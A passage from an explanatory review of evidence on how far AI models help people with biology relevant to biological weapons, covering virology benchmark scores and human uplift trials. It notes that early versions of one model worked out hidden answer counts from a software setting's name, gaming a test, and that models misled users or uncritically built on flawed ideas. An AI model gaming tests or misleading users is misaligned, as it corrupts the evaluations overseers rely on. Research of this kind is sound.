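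The studies were not fully independent of one another. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists Gryphon Scientific as a participant in RAND's study, OpenAI's, and a test by Anthropic of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was significant. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were also testing their own products. Walsh says this creates a perceived conflict of interest, but adds that outside researchers can't count on getting models like the unrestricted GPT-4 that OpenAI gave the biologists in its study.

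Some of the conclusions soon changed as models became stronger. The *International AI Safety Report* records that OpenAI later judged its o1 models able to give experts meaningful help in planning how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium". Later trials at a computer, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, found much larger gains. Less than two years after its own trial had found no advantage, RAND published work by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that current models can already guide motivated users. They support this with examples of what the models can do, not with a new comparison with people who have only the internet.

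## How fast has the models' knowledge of biology grown?

Trials with people take months, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear, so progress from one model to the next shows up first in written tests of the models alone. The most useful record comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which virologists average 22%. A model released in December 2024 scored 35%, and one released in September 2026 scored 56%.

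### How the VCT works

SecureBio, the non-profit where Götting works, built the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest flagship model, explains the format. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for one wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. To get credit, a test-taker must pick every true statement and no false one. SecureBio limited the questions to practical virology, leaving out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

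For comparison, 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. According to Zhang and colleagues, the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues. Their average is therefore a score for specialists, not novices, using the internet without language models.

The strict marking makes differences in knowledge look larger than they are. Suppose every question has six statements and a test-taker's errors are independent. Someone who judges 78% of the statements correctly gets all six right 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who judges 87% correctly scores 43%, and someone who judges 91% correctly scores 57%. On these assumptions, the experts' score of 22% means that they judged about 78% of the statements correctly, and a model that scores two and a half times as high is only about 13 percentage points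 better at telling true statements from false ones. The marking rule is still defensible, because one wrong belief about a procedure can ruin an experiment.

### Scores since late 2024

The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from TakeoverBench's online tracker, *Biological weapons development*. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from SecureBio's own tests, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The last figure comes from OpenAI.

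| Model | Released or tested | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own fields | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52% |
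| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 56% |

The best score rose by nine points in the four months between o1 and o3, or about two points a month, and by 12 in the 17 months after that, or less than one point a month. Some of the slowdown may come from refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions that could help with misuse, and a refusal earns no credit. If every refusal counted as a correct answer, Astra would score 63.1%, and the pace since o3 would be a little over one point a month. Both figures are upper bounds, since Astra would surely have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

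The test may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics they consider uncontroversial. If so, a model may be marked wrong on some questions where good virologists would dispute the official answer.

Small differences in the table mean little. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the questions virologists could have written, a score of 56% has a margin of error of about five points either way. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 covers only how much the score varies when the model repeats the test. Scores also depend on how the test is run. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the newest models in the February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, yet two months later SecureBio called GPT-5.5's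 52% the highest it had recorded. The two groups must have run the test differently. SecureBio, for instance, reports separate scores for the full test and for the questions without images.

Published reports don't always help explain such gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available, and found that each gave useful details that the others left out.

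The models have also improved relative to human experts. When SecureBio published the test in April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat all of them, and GPT-5.5 was the second. However, there were about three dozen virologists, and each answered only some of the questions.

Openly available models have also outscored experts. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 52% for Beam on 107 text-only questions from a second version of the VCT, against 21.1% for experts. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision.

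### Other tests of knowledge

The VCT has stayed useful for unusually long. In 2025, Lennart Justen tested 27 leading models on eight sets of biology questions. According to a summary of his results in the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), several models matched or beat experts on the biology parts of two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge). In November 2025, RAND researchers led by Sunishchal Dev also found that leading models outperformed experts on various biology tests.

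LAB-Bench has also quickly become less useful for comparing the best models. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, wrote it to test practical research skills such as working with biological sequences and finding mistakes in protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions). Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, consider LAB-Bench and WMDP "now largely saturated". A test is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them.

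ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, became hard again when OpenAI removed the answer options. Test-takers see a common published protocol with a serious error added, along with a description of the bad result, and have to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. The 80th-percentile scientist (someone who did better than four in five) scored 54%. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct.

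The free-answer format only partly explains Astra's lower score. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench also requires short written answers, and Astra scored 48% on it, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 36%. Its 156 questions concern 52 unpublished protocols that scientists use in their own laboratories. So Astra did better than the experts on obscure procedures, though it had done worse on widely known ones. This is probably because most trained biologists have met the common procedures but few know the habits of 52 different laboratories, whereas a model has been trained on text about nearly all of them.

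Refusals have also made another of OpenAI's tests almost impossible to interpret. On its 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, which is between those two scores. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may be near saturation and is considering retiring both.

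SecureBio has responded to saturation by writing harder questions. Its World Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Test-takers answer in their own words, and graders check each answer for points it must contain and errors it must avoid. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, writes in the same post as Donoughe that experts score under 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. On SecureBio's test of everyday molecular biology methods, scores rose less between the same two models, from 56% to 60%.

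Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find which questions still distinguish between models. This method, from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many questions no longer separate the models at all. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, so a single average over old and new questions would understate the latest progress.

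### Tasks that need software

Since 2025, SecureBio has also tested AI agents. ABC-Bench consists of three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. According to Mueller, biologists with doctorates averaged 24%, and the leading models matched or beat them. In one check, a robot followed a model's instructions to join pieces of DNA, and sequencing confirmed that it had worked. A single check doesn't show how often it would work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) claims that models match or exceed experts only on "certain tasks". GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on all three tasks, but sometimes made elementary coding mistakes, such as wrong indentation.

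ABLE tests how well general-purpose models can use biological design tools. Its nine tasks range from planning a protein redesign to choosing the best candidates, and the model has to find and run the tools itself. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, reported that agents used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a workflow with many steps. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on every task it attempted, though it refused to do the highest-level planning. In a newer test, SecureBio gave agents a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and had them rebuild the tool. Sol's versions reached, on average, 82% of the originals' published performance.

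According to Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for demanding work in synthetic biology. A protocol that reads well may still fail in the lab, so SecureBio's check with the robot is useful despite its small scale.

### Where the models are still weak

The models do worse when they have to interpret raw laboratory data. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks drawn from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The models receive photographs of gels and culture plates, microscope images and instrument readings, and must read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that, when allowed to reason at length, Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%.

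Astra made mistakes that a supervisor would expect a careful student to avoid. In one task, it correctly distinguished two patterns in a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not make a model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

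Choosing the next experiment is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, evaluated five agents on 20 decisions from real research in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records that the scientists had at the time and had to commit to a next step. Graders checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents met between 18% and 30%.

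The agents were much better at interpreting than at choosing, which the averages don't show. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something was, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then gave Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five key decisions that every agent had got wrong. The hints pointed to evidence Astra already had, and it got all five decisions right. One decision was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the hint raised Astra's score on that task from 4 of 20 criteria to 15. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. If so, a trained biologist who asks the right question could get much better results from Astra than it produces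 alone, while a novice might not know what to ask. But the people who wrote the hints knew both the right answers and the agents' mistakes, which no real user would.

LabBench probably also understates the agents' ability. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, ran each agent only once per task, and treated the laboratory's decision as correct even though another choice might have been defensible. It published no score for human experts, so a biologist might score far above 41% or fairly close to it. The company also sells such tasks to AI developers.

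Another new test, AI Scientists' Last Exam, linked seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments, according to DeepTech. The experiments were in chemistry, such as mixing solutions to reach a target colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 when it optimised mixtures in a simulation and 16.5 when it used real instruments. In 20 runs the equipment developed a fault that the model wasn't told about, and the model got back to its target in 12. The Gemini model that had been best at optimising did not recover in any of its three runs.

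Models also still have difficulty predicting the results of unpublished experiments. OpenAI gave its models measurements for about half of several hundred variants of a well-studied human protein and had them predict how the rest would work. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would consider 0.60 a preliminary sign of a serious ability to design proteins.

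Longer research tasks combine several of these difficulties. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology tests are narrow and measure only knowledge, while research problems are often ambiguous. The test, from OpenAI, has 750 tasks written by experts. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports pass rates of 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 36.1% for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. The models did better when the whole task was in text than when they had to use figures or data files, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*.

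### From a test score to uplift

Astra's 34-point lead over the experts on the VCT probably overstates its advantage over the internet, partly because the question writers deliberately looked for problems that searching doesn't solve, which kept the internet-only score low. Most questions in a real project are easier to look up.

Suppose a project involves ten questions, eight of them ordinary and two as hard as those in the VCT. A specialist answers 95% of the ordinary ones correctly with or without a model. She gets 22% of the hard ones right with the internet alone, and 56% if she copies the model's answers. Using the model therefore raises her average score across all ten questions from 80% to 87%. But if a single wrong answer ruins the project, it raises her chance of success from 3% to 21%. The same test scores can thus mean a small advantage or a large one, depending on how many hard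 questions a project involves and how much damage a mistake does.

The example also assumes that she uses the model perfectly, which real users don't. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners using models scored only about 28% on the VCT. Active Site, the non-profit behind the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, compares passing such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't predict how well someone drives (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*).

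Multiple-choice questions also distort the results, because the options reveal which details might matter, and noticing the relevant detail is often the hard part of troubleshooting. Astra scored below the experts on ProtocolQA once OpenAI removed the options. A high multiple-choice score is therefore better evidence that a model can check a user's ideas than that it can come up with the right one.

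Leaked answers could inflate scores too, because a model may have memorised questions and answers that reached the web before it was trained. Test writers guard against this by keeping questions private, as SecureBio does with several of its tests, or by using unpublished material, as OpenAI did for TroubleshootingBench. Beam's result is somewhat reassuring about the VCT. If the second version's questions are new, memorised answers are unlikely to explain why a model scored 52% on them, against 21% for experts. Test software can also leak hints. In a test of protein binding, OpenAI did not tell its models how many of the five candidates were correct, but some early versions of Astra worked it out from the name of a setting in the software, which included the words "single_true".

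A more lasting problem is that experts write the answers. Once a model knows more than they do, they can't tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong when the two disagree. Donoughe's solution is to have models predict the results of new experiments, so that the answers come from the experiments. He admits that this won't work for judging a new idea or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. He and Mueller also call it "an open question" how test scores translate into real-world risk.

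### Do gains in biology follow gains in general ability?

The argument that AI's edge will grow assumes that general-purpose models get better at biology as they improve overall. The long record supports this assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic did not design any of the models in the VCT table specifically for virology, but the best score still rose by 21 points in 21 months. *Reasoning4Sciences* also reports that researchers in immunology and infection mainly test general-purpose models with extended reasoning, rather than specialised models.

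The most recent step fits the premise less well. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*; the VCT and BioBasicsBench figures are repeated from above.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 94.6% | 96.0% |
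| LifeSciBench | life-science research tasks | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | judgement in computational biology | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| VCT | virology troubleshooting | about 54% | 55.8% |
| BioBasicsBench | everyday laboratory data | 43.8% | 66.7% |

Astra is far better than Sol at mathematics and scientific computing, but only slightly better on three of the four biology tests. All three leave plenty of room for improvement, so saturation doesn't explain the small gains. (The LifeSciBench scores are much higher than the pass rates from June and seem to come from a different version of the test or a different way of marking it.) On the fourth test, BioBasicsBench, Astra scored 23 points higher than Sol. Its tasks depend on reading images closely, and Astra also improved from 76.9% to 92.7% on a general test of finding items on a computer screen. General progress may therefore carry over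 to biology when it improves a skill that had limited the model on biology tasks. But better mathematics does little to help someone whose experiment failed because of an undocumented quirk in the procedure.

Training aimed at biology also makes a difference. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench was ten points higher than GPT-5.5's, although OpenAI built the test, ran it and used it to present its own model.

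Developers can also deliberately limit what models learn about biology or which biology questions they answer. OpenAI attributes some of the large changes in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to changes in its abilities. Some developers intervene earlier, when choosing training data. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from this data, and that several leading models were designed using these lists. If this filtering works, models could fall behind on the most hazardous parts of virology while still improving at ordinary molecular biology. A low score on a virology test would then be a poor guide to how much the same model could help in laboratories that do other kinds of biology.

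## How much does AI help people with biology done on a computer?

Trials since 2025 suggest that models help people a great deal with hard biology questions that have definite answers. Models help less with complete plans, and even trained biologists using strong models have left serious errors in them. None of these trials involved laboratory work.

### Beginners and hard questions

Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains, in a study where 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks. Six sets were written questions on subjects such as virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The other two required programming. The novices had up to 13 hours for one of these, a virology problem in several parts, and up to an hour and a half for most written questions.

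The ten people from non-technical fields answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results both ways. The 47 people with technical training usually did one programming task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

People working with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Real users also switch between models, but using several makes it hard to tell which one helped most. These three came out in the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have followed.

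Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17% after statistical adjustment, about three and a half times the roughly 5% for novices with the internet alone. They report the difference as "4.16 times" as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. The gain varied widely from task to task.

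| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The long virology problem is the only one of the eight sets on which models didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding information, and a person who already has the right document gains little. But only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. On another programming task, nobody in either group scored any points.

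Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on human pathogens, and 28% against 22% on the VCT. The experts did better on molecular biology methods, scoring 33% against the novices' 25%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. The novices' six-point lead on the VCT is also smaller than the margin of error on their score, which is about 11 points. Two people answered each of the 60 VCT questions, so there were only roughly 60 answers in each condition.

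### Why models alone often did better

On molecular biology methods, the best model working alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of the novices who could consult it. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 61% and the novices 42%. Part of the difference comes from picking the best model after seeing all the scores, which a user can't do. On human pathogens, the average model scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the people using models.

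The rest probably comes from novices overruling correct answers. Suppose a model answers 49% of the questions correctly and a novice alone answers 5% correctly. If she copies the model's answers to half of the questions and answers the other half herself, she scores 27%. Strict marking makes this worse on three of the six written sets, including the VCT, because a person who changes one item in a model's correct answer gets no marks for the question.

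Participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though this may be because people deferred more on questions where the models gave clear and correct answers. They also found that participants tried to check the models' output in 83% of cases and were unsure about conflicting answers from different models in 52%.

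Novices were poor judges of when they were right, though somewhat better with models. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without.

People did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 28% while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. However, the researchers stopped collecting data for the exam early because some participants had found its questions online, which could also explain the higher score.

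Safeguards seem to have hindered people very little. In 89.6% of cases, the written comments of people with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure is uncertain, partly because people can run into refusals without writing about them. The percentages are also consistent with a total of 77 cases, but the study had only 57 people, so some people were probably counted more than once. The researchers used language models to sort the comments, and these models labelled 22% of the internet-only cases as describing a refusal by a model, although people in that group were not supposed to be using one.

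### Complete plans

A larger study of novices found no comparable gain in biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unnamed model before its release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most of the researchers worked at Amazon. The 139 biology participants had taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not finished a biology degree. They played an attacker in a fictional scenario and wrote a plan covering every stage from obtaining resources onwards.

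Of these people, 49 used the model from the start and 90 used the internet. On a second day, 45 of the internet users revised their plans with the model's help. Experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The measure had to meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and again for revised plans. No biology measure met this demanding standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields in the study. Still, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of the biology cases.

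A model that helped people start a plan but not improve one would not meet this standard, so the result doesn't show that the model was useless. By the standard formula, groups of 49 and 90 give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance after the correction, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also say the comparison groups had internet access "instead" of the model. If people with the model had no search engine, the study compared a model with the internet, whereas most trials compare the internet plus a model with the internet alone.

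Everyone who revised a plan had the model, so any improvement on the second day would include the benefit of having more time. That should have made uplift easier to find, but the model still fell short in biology.

Amazon's model may have been weaker than those available to Zhang's participants, but differences between the tasks could also explain much of the disagreement. Most of Zhang's questions are hard to answer by searching, and a novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it. A plan has many parts that have to fit together, and its author has to decide what to ask about each one. RAND's 2024 trial also found no clear gain when people wrote complete plans.

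### Anthropic's trials with stronger models

Anthropic has published several small trials in its system cards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one from 2025 and lists none for six other AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In that trial, groups of eight to ten hired participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

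In later trials, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence were asked to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the literature. Anthropic ran such a trial with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The group of ten who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as the group of 11 who had only the internet.

For the next trial, in 2026, Anthropic compared six people who had only the internet with 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 who used Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Each person had 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own. The trial had 28 people, and summaries that give the sample as 33 include the five automated runs. The Mythos Preview group averaged 0.64 of the available points, against 0.37 for the internet-only group, and Anthropic called the Mythos Preview group's protocols significantly better.

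The markers checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Every protocol had at least two. Protocols from people using Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, and those from people using Opus 4.6 had 6.6. Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8.

Those averages show that success can remain unlikely even after a large gain in points. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 0.03% of protocols would avoid all of them at Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 failures. About 0.7% would at Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, and about 15% would at an average of 1.8. Mythos Preview's chance of a flawless protocol would be more than 25 times that of Opus 4.6, but a trial with 12 users would still very likely record no success. Real errors are likely to cluster in the weaker protocols, so a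 few careful people could do much better than the average suggests.

The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols of the biologists who used it. The model's protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those biologists' protocols. So on this task, a doctorate in biology and 16 hours of work added little to what the model could do alone. Zhang's novices showed the same pattern more strongly.

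In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a scenario involving a new biological threat. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group that used only the internet, so the trial can't show how much more the model helped than the internet would have.

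### Can a model replace a specialist?

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease.

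Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no teams with only the internet, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without the model.

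The markers estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce the same strategies. Saving that much time would matter even if the quality stayed the same, because a person with a few spare weekends could attempt work that once took months. But the markers made this estimate after reading polished documents, and nobody timed a team working without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the markers could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists noticed a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

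*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. Anthropic also disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological results, although it gave outside groups a version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers still thought Anthropic's main conclusion about the model was probably right.

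### When a model misleads a trained user

A wrong answer from a model can leave a trained biologist no better off than a web search would. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a test of this by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a hypothetical kind of microbe, a question whose answer was about to appear in a long technical report. Ten had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had only web search.

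The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two people without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010, marked the same way, scored 36. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and one unusual person in the group of two could account for all of it. The trial therefore can't show that the model made people do worse, but it gives no sign that the model helped.

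The participants' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Claude's output often included the claim that the microbe could not grow, and most participants accepted this and built their answers on it. Esvelt, who had helped write the technical report, then questioned the model. He tried not to reveal what he knew, but kept asking it for examples and asking it to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. The resulting summary scored 80, while the same approach with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5.

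Esvelt concedes that he may have given unintentional hints and that his knowledge kept the conversation on topic. Even so, the gap between 28.5 and 80 suggests that Sonnet could work out much of the answer but didn't give it to people who accepted its first reply. Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

Deferring to the model was linked with higher scores in Zhang's study, but here it seems to have misled people. The two results are compatible, because deferring helps when the model is more likely to be right than the user. A novice who is right 5% of the time on hard questions with known answers should nearly always copy a model that is right 40% of the time. But when nobody has answered a question in print, a trained biologist's own doubts may be a better guide than the model's confidence. Users often can't tell which kind of question they are asking.

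### Are the gains growing?

The reported ratios fell from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.7 for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that newer models help less, because the participants and the task also changed. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants in Anthropic's earlier trials as novices, while those in the two later trials had doctorates.

A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. The ratio can be at most 2.7 if the internet-only group scores 37%, compared with 20 if it scores 5%. The table therefore also shows the number of points gained and the share of the gap to a perfect score that the model closed. For example, if people score 40% without AI and 70% with it, the model has closed half of the gap.

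| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Points gained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 27% | 53% | 1.97 | 26 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | 27 | 43% |

The two scores for Opus 4.5 are inferred. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, puts the lowest average on Anthropic's chart at 0.27, for a control group. That was probably the separate control group from the Opus 4.5 trial. Multiplying 0.27 by 1.97 gives the second score, 0.53.

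Zhang's novices gained the most and the users of Mythos Preview the least when uplift is measured as a ratio, but the order reverses when it is measured as the share of the gap closed. Both measures describe the same results correctly, so a claim that uplift is rising or falling means little unless it specifies the measure. A larger problem, which none of these measures solves, is that the trials used different people and different tasks, and a point on a multiple-choice question is not worth the same as a point on a protocol.

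The two virology trials are the easiest to compare. If the inferred scores are right, the model added about 26 points in one and 27 in the other, and the ratio fell only because the second internet-only group scored higher. The two internet-only groups had 11 and six people, so the difference in their scores could easily be chance. It could also be that internet resources had improved or that the second group was better at searching.

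Comparing models within one trial avoids some of these problems. Mythos Preview users made about a third fewer critical errors than Opus 4.6 users under the same conditions, which suggests that the stronger model helped more. But Opus 4.6 users made more errors (6.6) than Opus 4.5 users did in the earlier trial (5.6). Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

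These differences roughly follow the models' scores on the VCT. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored about 48%, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Mythos Preview, and biology experts who tested both newer models rated Mythos 5.1 no more helpful than Mythos 5. There are too few models here to establish a relationship, especially since the human results come from such small groups. If the relationship holds, though, uplift on paper should rise only when a new model is clearly better at biology.

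Trained biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained less than one point on a ten-point accuracy scale, while those with Mythos Preview gained 27 points out of 100, about three times as much relative to its scale. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but both companies removed most refusals and recruited people with doctorates. This is the best sign that AI's benefit to trained users has grown, though it rests on two trials.

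The series can't include more recent models because Anthropic's biology exercises for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had no internet-only group. To measure growth, a developer would have to give the same task to similar people with each new model, mark it the same way, and run a new internet-only group each time to see whether the internet was getting better too.

### Who gets a useful edge first?

Esvelt predicts an order in which models might become able to help people with a new biological threat. At first, a model can't reason about the threat. Then it can help an expert who already understands the threat, later an expert who doesn't, and finally someone with no training. He adds that a model could skip a stage. On this view, trained biologists would get useful help before novices do, so trials on novices would detect the risk late.

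Anthropic's recent tests support part of this argument. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into later work. Scientists in Anthropic's fellowship programme said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. In chemistry tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped users more if they had more expertise, although the internet-only comparison involved just ten chemists.

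Experts, however, have less to gain. Reviewers of Mythos Preview repeatedly observed that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at recognising errors outside their own field. The crop exercises, which don't rely on users' impressions, support the reviewers' observation, since generalists with a model came close to specialists or beat them. Experts working with Mythos Preview produced largely feasible plans, but Anthropic acknowledges that such experts could find a credible route without it, so the plans are evidence of the experts' knowledge more than of uplift.

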